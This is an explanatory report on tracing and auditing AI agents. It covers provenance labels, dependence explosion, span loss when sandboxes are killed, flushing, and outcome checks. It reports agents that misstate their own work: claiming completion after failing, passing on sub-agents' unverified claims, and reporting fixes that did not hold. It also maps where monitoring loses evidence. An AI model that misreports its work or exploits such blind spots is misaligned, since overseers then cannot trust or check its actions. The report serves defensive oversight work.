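Ancestry and timing both fail for the two o'clock job, because the scheduler starts it many hours after the agent has finished. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, store the connection with the files instead. Their tool also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it creates a numbered label for the process that sent it, and the label then spreads by fixed rules:

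- A process passes its label to every child process it starts.
- A process that writes to a file passes its label to the file's *inode*, the kernel's own record of the file.
- A process that later opens or runs that file takes over the file's label.
- A process that sends data over a network connection passes its label to the connection's *socket*, the kernel's record of it, and a process that receives data takes over the socket's label.

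Suppose, for this comparison, that the sub-agent works directly on the server that runs the scheduler, so that one kernel handles both.

| Time | Event | Ancestry | Time window | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The sub-agent's process edits the script | Descends from the agent | Just after a model response | Passes to the script |
| 16:12 | It saves the job in a schedule file | Descends from the agent | Just after a model response | Passes to the schedule file |
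| 02:00 | The scheduler reads that file and starts the job | Descends from the scheduler | Almost ten hours too late | Passes to the scheduler, then to the job |
| 02:01 | The job sends out the totals | Descends from the scheduler | Almost ten hours too late | Appears in the record of the connection |

Matching arguments doesn't help the older method link the two o'clock job to the agent, because AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree before it compares anything. Even if it kept them, and matched the script's name in the model's response to the name in the job, the script ran under that name every night before the repair, so the match wouldn't show that the agent had affected this run.

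With the label, an investigator can trace the wrong totals back to the model traffic that produced the edit. But the label may not identify a single model call. In one of the paper's case studies, five model interactions shared a label, so the investigator would still have to read the exchanges to find where the model chose the column.

The label also exists only in one kernel's memory. In the original version of the case, the edited script goes through the company's code repository and may run on another machine, which would not have the label. In a sandbox, operators may not be able to attach probes to the kernel at all.

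Bao and colleagues ran three similar tasks five times each, with both tools and with AgentLoupe's labels switched off.

| Task | AgentSight, in its own paper | AgentSight, in AgentLoupe's tests | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

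A monitor can't make compiling faster, so the negative figure gives some idea of the random variation. According to the paper's text, compiling keeps the overhead of spreading labels to a minimum, but its figures suggest the opposite. Switching the labels on added 7.8 percentage points to the overhead of compiling, more than for either of the other tasks. This is plausible because compiling opens and writes many files.

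The evidence that the labels work comes from two case studies. In the first, an agent scheduled a harmful job that later opened a network connection. In the second, one session left a harmful instruction in a file, and a separate session later followed it. AgentLoupe traced both back to the model exchanges that started them. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how many false links the labels create or how many real ones they miss.

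*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar design, repeated more times. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of processor. Langfuse, a tracing product for AI applications, recorded the agent's own steps but did not link them to the unrelated program, because the file carried no trace context. Every run used the same prepared sequence, so the result shows that the mechanism is repeatable, but not how well it handles the variety of real agent runs.

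Agent-Warden doesn't cover files that a program maps into its memory, or data that passes through pipes and sockets. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, or earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and drops its record of the file. A restart at midnight would therefore break the link to the two o'clock job.

### What earlier provenance research found

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which records how information moves between processes, files and network connections from the time a computer starts until it shuts down. This record is called *whole-system provenance*, and CamFlow builds it as a graph. If a process reads a file and then changes it, a simple graph would show the file and the process depending on each other. CamFlow avoids this circle by adding a new version of an object each time information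 flows into it, so the second version of the file depends on the process, which depends on the first version.

A provenance graph could connect the two o'clock job to the agent's process. But Bao and colleagues point out that the graph can't trace the job any further back, because it doesn't record individual exchanges with the model. AgentLoupe's main addition is to start the trace at those exchanges.

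According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), missing events can break the path between a cause and its effect, and incorrect events can make an uninvolved process look responsible. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, four tools that build provenance graphs lost 90 to 100 per cent of events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, lost none, but it only writes a stream of system calls and leaves the graph to be built later.

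These tests used bursts of 50,000 operations, which is probably more demanding than a typical agent run, and they didn't include AgentSight, AgentLoupe or Agent-Warden. But a label depends on an unbroken series of events. If the monitor misses the event in which the sub-agent writes the script, the script never gets its label, and nothing later in the record shows that an event was missed.

### When everything ends up linked

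The opposite failure is over-linking, which provenance researchers call dependence explosion. Cui and colleagues' formula for spreading labels shows how it arises. Let *τ* be a row with one entry for each process and file, where 1 means "linked to the agent" and 0 means "not linked". Let *C* be a matrix for the current event, with a 1 in the row of the object that passes on information and the column of the object that receives it. After the event,

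*τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾)*

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition, and ∨ is "or" applied to each entry. If the entries stand for the agent, the script, the job and the spreadsheet, the row starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). It becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) when the agent edits the script, (1, 1, 1, 0) when the job reads it, and (1, 1, 1, 1) when the job writes the spreadsheet. The formula never turns a 1 into a 0, so the number of linked objects never decreases.

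Agent-Warden also links a parent process to each child that finishes, even if the parent ignores the child's results. If the parent has already ended, the link may go to the system process that adopted the child. Any programs that process starts later inherit the link.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, shows how severe this problem can be. An investigator wanted to know which site had sent a user a harmful file through a web browser. The user had visited 11 websites in 29 minutes, but the graph contained 225 connections, almost all of them linked to the browser. Any of the browser's connections could have been the source. Timing didn't identify it, because the last connection before the browser saved the file was to Google.

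BEEP divides a long-running process into units that each handle one input, such as a click or an email. Most such programs have a central loop that handles one input at a time, so BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit and records when one unit hands data to another. In the browser case, this reduced the graph from 354 links to 23 and kept the path to the right email and website. AgentLoupe similarly starts a new label for each independent prompt and records the old label as related, so an investigator can follow the connection without merging the two sets of events.

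Shared files cause the same problem. In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar give the example of a command shell's history file. Every shell reads the file when it starts and also writes to it, so each session seems to depend on all the earlier ones. The resulting graph can have millions of nodes.

The tool MORSE reduces suspicion over time. It gives each process an integrity score *s* between 0 and 1, and treats the process's data as suspicious when the score is below 0.5. For a process that otherwise seems harmless, MORSE periodically replaces *s* with the larger of *s* and *d·s + (1 − d)·0.75*, where *d* controls how quickly the score rises. If *d* were 0.75, the score of a process that had just read completely untrusted data would rise from 0 to 0.19, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.51, so its data would stop counting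 as suspicious after four periods. MORSE also reduces suspicion each time a harmless process writes suspicious data to a file. On data from two staged attack exercises, these rules made the graphs 35 times smaller without losing any significant attacker activity.

Fading suits attacks because a process taken over by harmful data usually misbehaves soon afterwards. Ordinary mistakes don't follow that pattern. For example, the wrong column has no effect until the job runs. AgentLoupe lets users set an expiry time for labels, but an eight-hour limit would remove the link between the repair and the two o'clock job. Without a limit, the scheduler could keep the sub-agent's label after reading the schedule file and pass it on to jobs unrelated to the repair.

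To choose between these settings, a company would need to know how many links are false and how many are missing. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measures both kinds of error for NeuroTaint, which tracks information flow in agents, using cases with known answers. NeuroTaint's precision, the share of reported flows that were real, was 0.92, and its recall, the share of real flows that it found, was 0.94. An earlier tool, FIDES, scored 0.51 and 0.54. Most of the flows that NeuroTaint missed preserved only the meaning of a text or went from one session to another. AgentLoupe's second case study also crosses sessions, so a labelled test of such cases would be particularly useful.

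### Effects inside a remote service

When an agent queries a database on another server, probes on the agent's machine can record the connection and how much data was sent over it. Probes at the encryption library may also capture the query's text. Neither kind of probe can show whether the database ran the query, how many rows it changed, or whether a rule stored in the database then changed a second table. That evidence is in the database's own audit log, which is also useful because the agent didn't write it.

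The two records need a shared identifier. Without one, the investigator can only guess from the times which entries belong together.

| Effect | Record on the agent's machine | Record of the effect itself | Identifier that can connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the orders database | Connection, and perhaps the query text | Database audit log | Trace identifier, if the program sends it and the database logs it |
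| Edit sent to the code repository | Processes, files and a connection | Repository history | Commit hash, a value computed from the edit and its history |
| Job added to a remote scheduler | Connection, and perhaps the request | Scheduler's log | Job number that the scheduler returns |
| Email with the totals | Connection to the mail server | Mail server's log | Message identifier in the email's header |

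If a company controls both machines, it can also match the network traffic between them. CamFlow identifies each packet by its addresses, port numbers and sequence number, which are normally the same at both ends. Pasquier and colleagues note that matching packets takes extra work when equipment between the machines rewrites the addresses. Matching also can't separate queries from several agents that share one connection. Pasquier and colleagues treat database rows as a separate layer of provenance, which the database has to supply and someone has to connect to the kernel's record.

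Customers can't install probes on a service that another company runs, such as a hosted chat or code repository, so an investigator can see only what the provider logs and is willing to share. A delegation identifier in the log would show which grant covered the action, but one grant can cover hundreds of requests, so the investigator also needs an identifier for the individual request.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that computes an *idempotency key* from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. The software sends the same key with every attempt at that action, and a service that supports such keys carries out the action at most once. If the service also logs the key, an investigator can tell that two requests with the same key were attempts at one action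 rather than separate decisions.

### Checking the resulting state

A tool's reply can be wrong about what happened. Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call by the action *a*, the reply *r*, and the state of the outside world before and after, *S* and *S′*. Most agent software assumes that *r* faithfully reports the change from *S* to *S′*. They list four ways in which this assumption fails:

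- The service carries out the action, but the reply arrives too late or not at all.
- The action succeeds, but a read immediately afterwards returns old data.
- The service carries out only part of the action and may still report success.
- Another program changes the data between the agent's last look and its action.

In the first case, a sub-agent that gets no reply from the scheduler may ask again, and the sales department then gets two emails every night. The remedy is to define the intended result as a condition on *S′* and read the state to test it. For the scheduled job, the condition could be:

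*C(S′) = [exactly one such job exists] ∧ [it runs at 02:00] ∧ [it runs the edited script]*

The check must cover a job's time as well as its existence, because otherwise a job with the wrong time would pass. It returns true, false or unknown, and the software repeats the action only if the answer is false. Mansoor and colleagues found that, in 300 simulated runs, this method produced fewer duplicate actions than ordinary retries and completed about as many tasks.

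The agent's own account needs the same scrutiny. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of a database. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents that explicitly announce completion still did so in 75.8 per cent of their failures. Models that judged the runs from transcripts often rated failed runs as successful because they took a confident closing message as evidence.

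*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. The changes were supposed to go to a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository, but the agent had created a new branch in the main repository. Every step had succeeded, and only checking the contributor's branch would have revealed the problem.

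A false claim can also spread between agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. In the sales-report case, the first agent tells the engineer that the report works again, but it may be relying only on the sub-agent's claim.

Test environments for agents show how to read the state directly. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the checking software queries a business system's database or programming interface before each run, to confirm that the desired result isn't already there, and again afterward. *LegacyWorld* (2026) also checks the files, database rows and application state it monitors for changes that nobody requested. A check that looks only for the intended change would pass an agent that updated the right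 patient's phone number but also deleted another patient's record.

The timing of the check also matters. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a test in which a background process brought a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test write succeeded in the brief moment before the fault returned. The independent outcome checks rejected all 11 reports, but a single check made in that same brief moment could also have wrongly shown the fault as fixed.

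For the sales report, a useful check would run after two o'clock and compare the new total with the company's accounts. If the sub-agent wrote the check and again used sales before refunds, its total would match the report's and the check would pass. A comparison with the accounts would show that the total was too high, but someone else could have edited the script that evening, so the investigator would still need the repository's history or a label on the file to connect the error to the sub-agent.

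## What is lost when the machines exist only for minutes?

AgentLoupe's labels, AgentSight's process tree and any spans the harness hasn't sent yet exist only on the machine where the agent runs, so they are lost when the platform deletes that machine. How much is lost depends on how long the machine runs, how it stops, and how much telemetry has already been sent elsewhere.

### How long the environments live

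Containers take few resources to start because they share their host's kernel, and many last only seconds. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60 per cent of containers last one minute or less. In 2019, half lasted at least five minutes, according to the company's founder in Computer Weekly's *Sysdig*. Sysdig sells security software for containers and counted containers of every kind, so its figure is only a rough guide to the sandboxes that agents use.

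Platforms that rent out environments publish their limits. AWS Lambda, a service for serverless functions, runs an ordinary function for up to 15 minutes at a time, according to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, gives each session its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* lists the limits for these microVMs. According to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a newer option runs agents on larger rented servers in the customer's own AWS account. E2B and Vercel offer hosted sandboxes that a program can start on demand.

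| Environment | When it stops by default | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda function | At the function's time limit | 15 minutes, or up to a year for a "durable" function that can pause |
| AgentCore microVM | After 15 idle minutes | 8 hours |
| AgentCore on larger servers | At the session's time limit | 14 days |
| E2B sandbox | After 5 minutes | 1 or 24 hours without a pause, depending on the plan |
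| Vercel sandbox session | After 5 minutes | 45 minutes or 24 hours, depending on the plan |

E2B and Vercel sandboxes last five minutes by default. When an E2B sandbox reaches its limit, the default action is "kill", which permanently deletes its disk and memory. When a session's microVM stops, AgentCore also wipes its memory.

### A sandbox killed between two exports

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the libraries that create spans, explains why the end of a run is the part most likely to be missing. The standard batch processor accepts only finished spans. By default, it sends a batch every 5 seconds, or sooner if 512 spans are waiting. Its queue holds 2,048 spans, and it drops any that arrive when the queue is full. An agent that finishes a span every few seconds never comes close to either number, so the 5-second timer determines when its spans leave the machine.

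Suppose the sales-report agent runs in a sandbox with a five-minute limit, and setup takes the first four minutes. The harness sends batches at 292 and 297 seconds, but the platform kills the sandbox at 300, before the next batch is due at 302.

| Span | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) | Reaches the backend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent report-repair` | 240.0 | Open | No |
| `chat` | 240.0 | 246.0 | Yes |
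| `execute_tool start_subagent` | 246.0 | Open | No |
| `invoke_agent database-reader` | 246.0 | Open | No |
| `chat` | 246.0 | 253.0 | Yes |
| `execute_tool run_query` | 253.0 | 253.4 | Yes |
| `chat`, which picks the column | 253.4 | 268.0 | Yes |
| `execute_tool edit_script` | 268.0 | 268.5 | Yes |
| `chat` | 268.5 | 279.0 | Yes |
| `execute_tool shell`, the test | 279.0 | 288.0 | Yes |
| `chat`, which requests the job | 288.0 | 296.4 | Yes |
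| `execute_tool schedule_job` | 296.4 | 297.8 | No, it is still in the queue |
| `chat` | 297.8 | Open | No |

Eight of the thirteen spans reach the backend, but none of their parents do, because both `invoke_agent` spans were still open. The eight share a trace identifier, but nothing shows that one agent started the other. The span for the scheduling call, which leads to wrong totals being sent out ten hours later, is also missing. If the harness recorded message text, the last surviving `chat` span shows that the model's output included a request for the job, but not whether the scheduler accepted it. The scheduler's own span, if it produces one, survives because the scheduler runs on another machine.

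OpenTelemetry also specifies a simple processor, which passes each span to the exporter as soon as it ends. That would probably have saved the scheduling span, but would have required a network request for every span. The four spans that were still open would have been lost anyway.

In *Proposal*, arminru (2019) asked OpenTelemetry for an option to export spans that are still running, and the request was still open in October 2024. One developer in the discussion describes a request that got stuck on a second machine. The backend showed the two steps that had finished, with a warning about an unknown parent, but not the stuck step he was looking for. In a change linked from the same discussion, the developers of Semgrep, a code scanner, report that their tracing library didn't close a span when an error occurred inside it, so they had never received a trace of a run that failed this way.

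This kind of loss distorts statistics as well as single investigations. If a company runs a thousand agents a day and 50 of them hit the time limit, those 50 have no root span. A dashboard that counts runs by root span will include only the other 950 and may show a failure rate close to zero.

### Recording the start as well as the end

A commenter in *Spans for long running tasks*, another OpenTelemetry discussion, suggests sending one record when a span starts and another when it ends. The specification already allows part of this, since a custom processor can run code at the start of every span. In the example above, the backend would then have a record of all thirteen spans, eight of them complete and five with a start but no end. The tree would be whole, and the investigator would know to look up a job in the scheduler.

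The backend is the weak point, because a span without an end time doesn't fit the standard format and few backends can display one. Newberg (2024), whose company Embrace monitors mobile apps, met the same problem on phones, where the operating system may kill an app in the middle of an upload. His team decided not to ignore unfinished spans, because customers would not see why their apps crashed. They also decided not to send spans without end times, because that would break compatibility with other OpenTelemetry tools. Pydantic's tracing product, Logfire, produces start records, which it calls pending spans, but Pydantic's *Release Notes* from 2024 state that only Logfire's own exporters receive them. A customer who sends the same traces to a different backend gets only finished spans.

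A program can avoid the format problem by writing the start and end as ordinary log entries. These also wait in a batch, though usually for less time. The specified delay for logs is one second, but the Python library waited five seconds until a correction in April 2026 (Manvi2402, 2026, *Fix BatchLogRecordProcessor default schedule_delay_millis to 1000ms per OTel spec*).

A start record with no end record may mean that the operation is still running, that the machine died, or that the end record was lost. Braintrust's *Traces appear empty or stuck in progress* warns users of its tracing product that a trace can show as "in progress" indefinitely if the program stopped before sending its last data. *Visibility Challenge*, a 2025 proposal, would have programs export partial spans at regular intervals to a separate component, which would close any that belong to a dead process. The proposal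 doesn't specify who decides that a process is dead, or how long it must be silent first. If a process sent updates every 30 seconds and was declared dead after missing three, a crash would take about 90 seconds to detect, and a sandbox paused for that long would also be declared dead.

### Flushing before the machine stops

A program that receives a warning before it stops can *flush*, which means sending everything in its queue at once. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, first sends the program a stop signal, SIGTERM. According to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, Kubernetes then waits 30 seconds by default and sends SIGKILL, which ends the program without letting it run any more code. Any clean-up command the developers have configured runs within the same 30 seconds.

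Thirty seconds is plenty of time to send a queue of small spans if the network is working. But 30 seconds is also OpenTelemetry's default limit for a single export, so one stalled export can use up the whole period. A flush sends only finished spans, so the program has to close the open ones first. Semgrep's developers changed their program to treat the termination signal as an error, so it closes each open span with an error message and then sends the trace. None of this helps when the kernel kills a program for using too much memory, because it sends SIGKILL without warning.

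Lambda allows much less time. When AWS shuts down an environment, a function with no *extension* (a helper registered with Lambda) gets no time. An extension that runs inside the function's process gets 500 milliseconds, and one that runs as a separate process gets 2 seconds.

Most Lambda telemetry is at risk soon after the function replies, because Lambda then freezes the environment, which stops the export timer. Unsent spans may go out late if another request arrives and Lambda thaws the environment, but otherwise they are never sent. Tools made for agents have the same problem. Langfuse tells users to flush before a function exits or freezes. In Cloudflare Workers, OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript doesn't export on a timer by default, so the developer's code has to trigger the export, according to the SDK guide *Tracing*.

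If a function flushes its telemetry before replying, the freeze can't interrupt the export, but the caller has to wait. InfoQ's *Using AWS Lambda Extensions to Run Post-Response Telemetry Flush* describes this problem at Lead Bank, where functions handle wire transfers and accounts. The functions usually finished their work in 25 to 200 milliseconds and then flushed. Occasionally the export stalled, the request reached its ten-second limit, and the caller got an error even though the function had finished its work. An agent that received such an error might well repeat the payment.

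Lead Bank solved this by registering the function as an extension. Lambda freezes the environment only when the function and every extension have requested the next event, so the bank's code replies first, then flushes, then requests the next event. The first version made that request too early, so flushes from one request ran into the next, and load tests at 100 requests per second produced timeouts. After the correction, 99 per cent of requests to the first service the engineers changed took 200 milliseconds or less, and they saw no drop in the number of traces. They didn't compare the traces with an independent count of requests, so they could have missed a small, steady loss. The flush is also limited to ten seconds, and failures no longer reach the caller, so someone has to set up an alert for them.

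### A collector outside the sandbox

Many companies send telemetry to a *collector*, a separate program that receives spans and forwards them to the backend. Lead Bank's collector ran beside the function in the same Lambda environment, so it froze whenever the function did. A collector on another machine keeps whatever it has already received, even if the sandbox shuts down abruptly.

The collector still can't collect what the program hasn't sent. *Visibility Challenge* describes an experimental way to shorten the sending step, in which the program writes each start, update and end into memory it shares with the collector. The collector can read this memory even after the program crashes, but if the platform deletes the whole sandbox, the memory survives only if it belongs to the host.

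A collector can also lose data. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* guarantees delivery only between one sender and one receiver. When the collector confirms that a batch has arrived, the program deletes its copy. If the collector then crashes before forwarding the batch, the spans are lost even though the collector confirmed receiving them. Writing each batch to disk before confirming it prevents most of these losses.

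### Short jobs, local files and snapshots

Many systems collect metrics by reading a program's counters at fixed intervals, so they can miss a short-lived sandbox entirely. If the collector reads every *T* seconds and a sandbox lives for *L* seconds, where *L* is shorter than *T*, the chance of catching the sandbox is *L/T*. With a 60-second interval, two out of three sandboxes that live for 20 seconds leave no reading. A single reading also can't show how memory use or spending rose before the end. Programs that live this briefly have to send their totals themselves or have a longer-lived component, such as a gateway, count for them.

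Local files can outlast the sandbox if the customer attaches persistent storage. AgentCore offers a directory that remains after a microVM ends, but the customer has to configure it before the run.

A snapshot before deletion keeps much more. E2B can pause a sandbox at its time limit instead of killing it, saving its disk and memory, including running processes. It keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely unless the customer sets an expiry. In the timeline above, the scheduling span would still be in the saved memory, and the harness could send it after the sandbox resumes.

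Resuming the sandbox also resumes the agent, which may carry on with its task when an investigator only wants to read the evidence. It is therefore safer to cut the sandbox off from its tools first. The automatic wake-up setting calls for the same caution because a single web request can restart the sandbox. A snapshot holds only the final state, so it may contain no trace of a file that the agent created and then deleted. It can also contain passwords and private data that were in memory.

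### Reused identifiers

Investigators often join records by machine name, network address or process number. These identifiers are fairly reliable on a server that runs for years, but a platform for short-lived machines may give the same address to one sandbox at 16:10 and to another at 16:15. Process numbers also start again at 1 inside most containers, so a record that "process 1 deleted the file" doesn't show which container the process ran in.

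Kubernetes partly addresses this by giving each pod (its unit of one or more containers) a unique identifier at creation, according to its *Pod Lifecycle*. A replacement pod can have the same name as the old one but has a new identifier, so a log that records only names can merge the two pods' records.

Lambda causes a subtler problem because it reuses environments. Files in the `/tmp` directory remain from one request to the next. If a request leaves a background process unfinished, Lambda freezes the process and resumes it when the environment is reused. Suppose an agent working for one engineer starts an upload and replies before the upload finishes. The upload may resume twenty minutes later, during a different engineer's request. Any method that assigns events to requests by time will then attribute the resumed upload to the second engineer's request.

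Snapshots can duplicate identifiers that should be unique. To start functions faster, Lambda can prepare one environment, save its memory and disk, and start many new environments from that copy. If the program chose its own identifier during the preparation, every copy has the same one. If it also seeded its random number generator then, two copies can produce the same trace identifiers, and the backend will merge two unrelated runs. The very small chance of a collision calculated earlier does not apply here, because it assumes that identifiers are generated independently. The program should choose its identifier and seed the generator after the environment is restored, using the hook that Lambda provides for running code at that point.

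The general remedy is to stamp every record with identifiers that nobody reuses. A stamp for the sales report might look like this:

```
run       repair-5f20c9
sandbox   sbx-83d1e7      start 2
image     sha256:9be4…
```

The image value is a *digest*, a hash of the files the platform built the sandbox from. Unlike a version name such as "latest", which can refer to different software on different days, a digest always refers to the same files. If the company has kept the image, an investigator can use the digest to rebuild the sandbox as it was at the start. The digest doesn't cover packages the agent installed during the run. The "start" number is how many times the platform has started this sandbox, which helps investigators separate work done before a pause from work done after it.

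### Clocks that disagree

A short-lived machine may not have time to correct its clock, and one restored from a snapshot can start with its clock set to when the snapshot was taken. If the sandbox and database clocks differ by a third of a second, a query can appear to finish before the agent sent it.

A matched pair of spans limits the error. Suppose that the harness records a tool call from 10.000 to 10.400 seconds by its own clock, and that the database records the resulting query from 10.500 to 10.620 by its clock. Let *θ* be the amount by which the database's clock is ahead. The query can't have started before the call or ended after it:

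*10.500 − θ ≥ 10.000* and *10.620 − θ ≤ 10.400*

Together these give *0.220 ≤ θ ≤ 0.500*, so the database's clock is between 0.22 and 0.50 seconds ahead. An investigator can subtract this range from the database's other timestamps, and more matched pairs may narrow it. Where the trace is broken, there is no matched pair, and an investigator can't confidently order events that are a few tenths of a second apart.

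### When one run outlasts many machines

Some runs last much longer than any machine they use. A repair may wait overnight for a manager's approval, and keeping a sandbox running all that time would be wasteful. AgentCore stops the microVM after 15 idle minutes. When the next request arrives with the same session identifier, AgentCore starts a new microVM, which can run for up to another 8 hours. Vercel makes the same distinction, but calls the lasting named object a sandbox and each start of a virtual machine inside it a session.

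When a run spans several machines, its records need a session identifier to link the parts of the run and a machine identifier to show where each part ran. AgentCore also leaves the customer to keep track of which user each session belongs to. A customer who loses that list can't tell whom the agent worked for, even with every session identifier intact.

Traces also have to survive an agent's move to another machine. Cloudflare produces one trace per turn and links the turns through a conversation identifier and a permanent agent identifier. Braintrust lets developers continue one trace across a restart, but only if the program saves the span's context in a database and reloads it afterwards. Otherwise, the first span after the restart is not connected to the earlier ones. Even with the context saved, a crash could interrupt a span left open overnight.

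A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which a run can continue. Lambda's durable functions save one automatically between steps and restart from the latest. The resumed agent doesn't remember anything it did after that checkpoint, but the effects in other systems remain. If the machine fails just after the sub-agent schedules the two o'clock job, and the last checkpoint is from just before, the resumed agent may schedule the job again. The record would then contain two requests, and an investigator would need something like the idempotency key described earlier to recognize them as one decision. A platform could also start two machines from the same checkpoint, and both would continue under the same run identifier.

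### Writing down an action before taking it

A crash leaves less uncertainty if the harness writes to a durable store, outside the sandbox, before each action. For example, the harness records that it is about to schedule a job, waits for the store to confirm the entry, makes the call, and then records the result. If an investigator later finds both entries, the tool returned that result. If only the first entry exists, the job may or may not exist, and the investigator can check the scheduler to find out. If neither entry exists, the harness didn't make the call.

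Each action then requires an extra trip over the network, which usually takes a few milliseconds, much less than a model call. The company also has to decide whether the agent should stop or act without a record when the store is unavailable. The method covers only what the harness itself does, not what happens inside a shell command.

Durable workflow systems record a program's progress outside the machine that runs it. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* gives an example in which the agent loop runs as a workflow and each model call is an *activity*, a step that a worker machine carries out on request. Temporal's server, which is separate from the workers, writes each request for an activity to a history before a worker begins and adds the result afterwards. If the worker dies, another one runs the workflow's code again from the beginning. The server supplies the results it already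 has, so the code can continue from the first step without a result and doesn't repeat completed model calls.

For an investigator, Temporal's history is better evidence than the spans from a machine that has stopped, because it lists the steps in order and includes the model's answers. But if a worker finishes an activity and stops before reporting the result, Temporal may run the activity again, and the history can't show whether the first attempt took effect. Tool calls appear as separate steps only if the developer has made them activities. A few agents run on systems like Temporal from the start, but moving an existing agent onto one means restructuring its code.

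### Where an observer can stand

An observer in a longer-lived place avoids many of these losses. Who can put one there depends on who owns the machine.

| Position | What an observer there can record | Own containers | Rented function | Rented microVM or sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the program | Prompts, model output, tool calls | Company | Company | Company, unless the platform also supplies the harness |
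| At the gateway | Calls that pass through it, and their delegation | Company | Company | Company |
| In the guest kernel | Processes, files, connections | No separate guest kernel | Platform | Company, if the platform allows probes |
| On the host | For containers, the same as in a guest kernel; for a microVM, mainly its start, stop, disk and traffic | Company | Platform | Platform |
| At the network edge | Addresses, times and amounts of data, but rarely contents, because most traffic is encrypted | Company | Platform, unless traffic goes through the company's network | Platform, unless traffic goes through the company's network |

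The program and the guest kernel give the most detail about the agent, but both disappear with the sandbox, while the gateway, the host and the network edge remain. A company that runs containers on its own servers can use one set of kernel probes on the host to follow the processes in every container and keep the record after each container ends. It loses that ability when it moves to microVMs on someone else's hosts. Little inside a microVM is visible from the host, so an operator there can't easily tell which program in the microVM wrote to the disk.

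Some new services fall between owning and renting servers. AgentCore's larger servers belong to the customer's account, but AWS starts, patches and scales them. AWS's *Understanding the Lambda Managed Instances execution environment* describes a similar arrangement for functions. Owning the account doesn't guarantee that the customer can install kernel probes, so a company that wants them should check before choosing the service. Several agents can also share one of AgentCore's larger servers and work in a common directory. Records from the host then have to distinguish the agents, for example by process, to show which one changed a file.

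Customers who can't reach the host depend on what the platform records. AWS explains that Lambda extensions can receive a function's logs as a stream, but they run in the same environment as the function and are lost with it. The line that Lambda itself writes to the log at the end of each request is more useful after a crash. It includes the request's identifier, its duration and, if it failed, a status such as "timeout". This gives an investigator the end time missing from spans that were still open. For agents that use a web browser, AWS's *Session management* describes recordings of network traffic and console messages, which AgentCore stores outside the browser session in a location the customer chooses.

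The platform's record of its machines can also be wrong. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, an AgentCore user reports that an agent was stuck in a loop and that the command to stop its session returned an error because AgentCore had already marked the session as terminated. The microVM was still running, and the user found logs but no command to list running microVMs. This is one customer's unconfirmed report, but if it is accurate, an investigator relying on the session's recorded end time would have ruled out that agent as the source of anything that happened afterwards.

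## How much can be recorded and kept, and who may read it?

Telemetry exported from a short-lived machine survives when the machine is deleted, but somebody then has to pay to store it and decide who can read it. Its volume depends mostly on whether it includes the text that the model read and wrote.

### Estimating the volume

An average event in Mishra and Sharad's small deployment takes up 588 bytes, including its delegation fields. Their synthetic tests range from 200,000 delegations a day with 20 events each to 2 million a day with 500 events each.

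| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Events a day | 4 million | 1 billion |
| Storage a day | 2.4 GB | 588 GB |
| Storage for six months | 430 GB | 108 TB |

These ranges are stress-test settings, so the totals don't show how busy real companies' agents are, but the number of events per run is realistic. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, reports tens to a few hundred spans in a typical run and 64 in a representative one.

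None of this includes prompts or tool results. Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. A harness that saves every input in full, including the earlier conversation, stores 2,000 tokens for the first call, 4,000 for the second and 100,000 for the last. The total is 2,000 × (50 × 51)/2, or 2.55 million tokens, which is about 10 MB at four bytes per token. Saving only the new text from each call would take 0.4 MB.

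*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents leave on disk, such as logs, checkpoints and saved conversations. These files differ from exported traces but hold much of the same content. Eight frameworks used the same model to answer questions about ten documents. SmolAgents saved nothing, and the other seven kept between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task. If each of 200,000 delegations a day left that much, they would produce between 64 GB and about 1 TB a day, compared with 2.4 GB for the bare events.

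A larger record isn't necessarily a better one. Six of the frameworks kept enough to rebuild the conversation behind every model call, and the most compact of the six used only 0.33 MB. Yu and colleagues checked this against a separate recording of 194 calls, and all of them matched. But three of the six keep the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in the program's code, so an investigator would also need the right version of that code.

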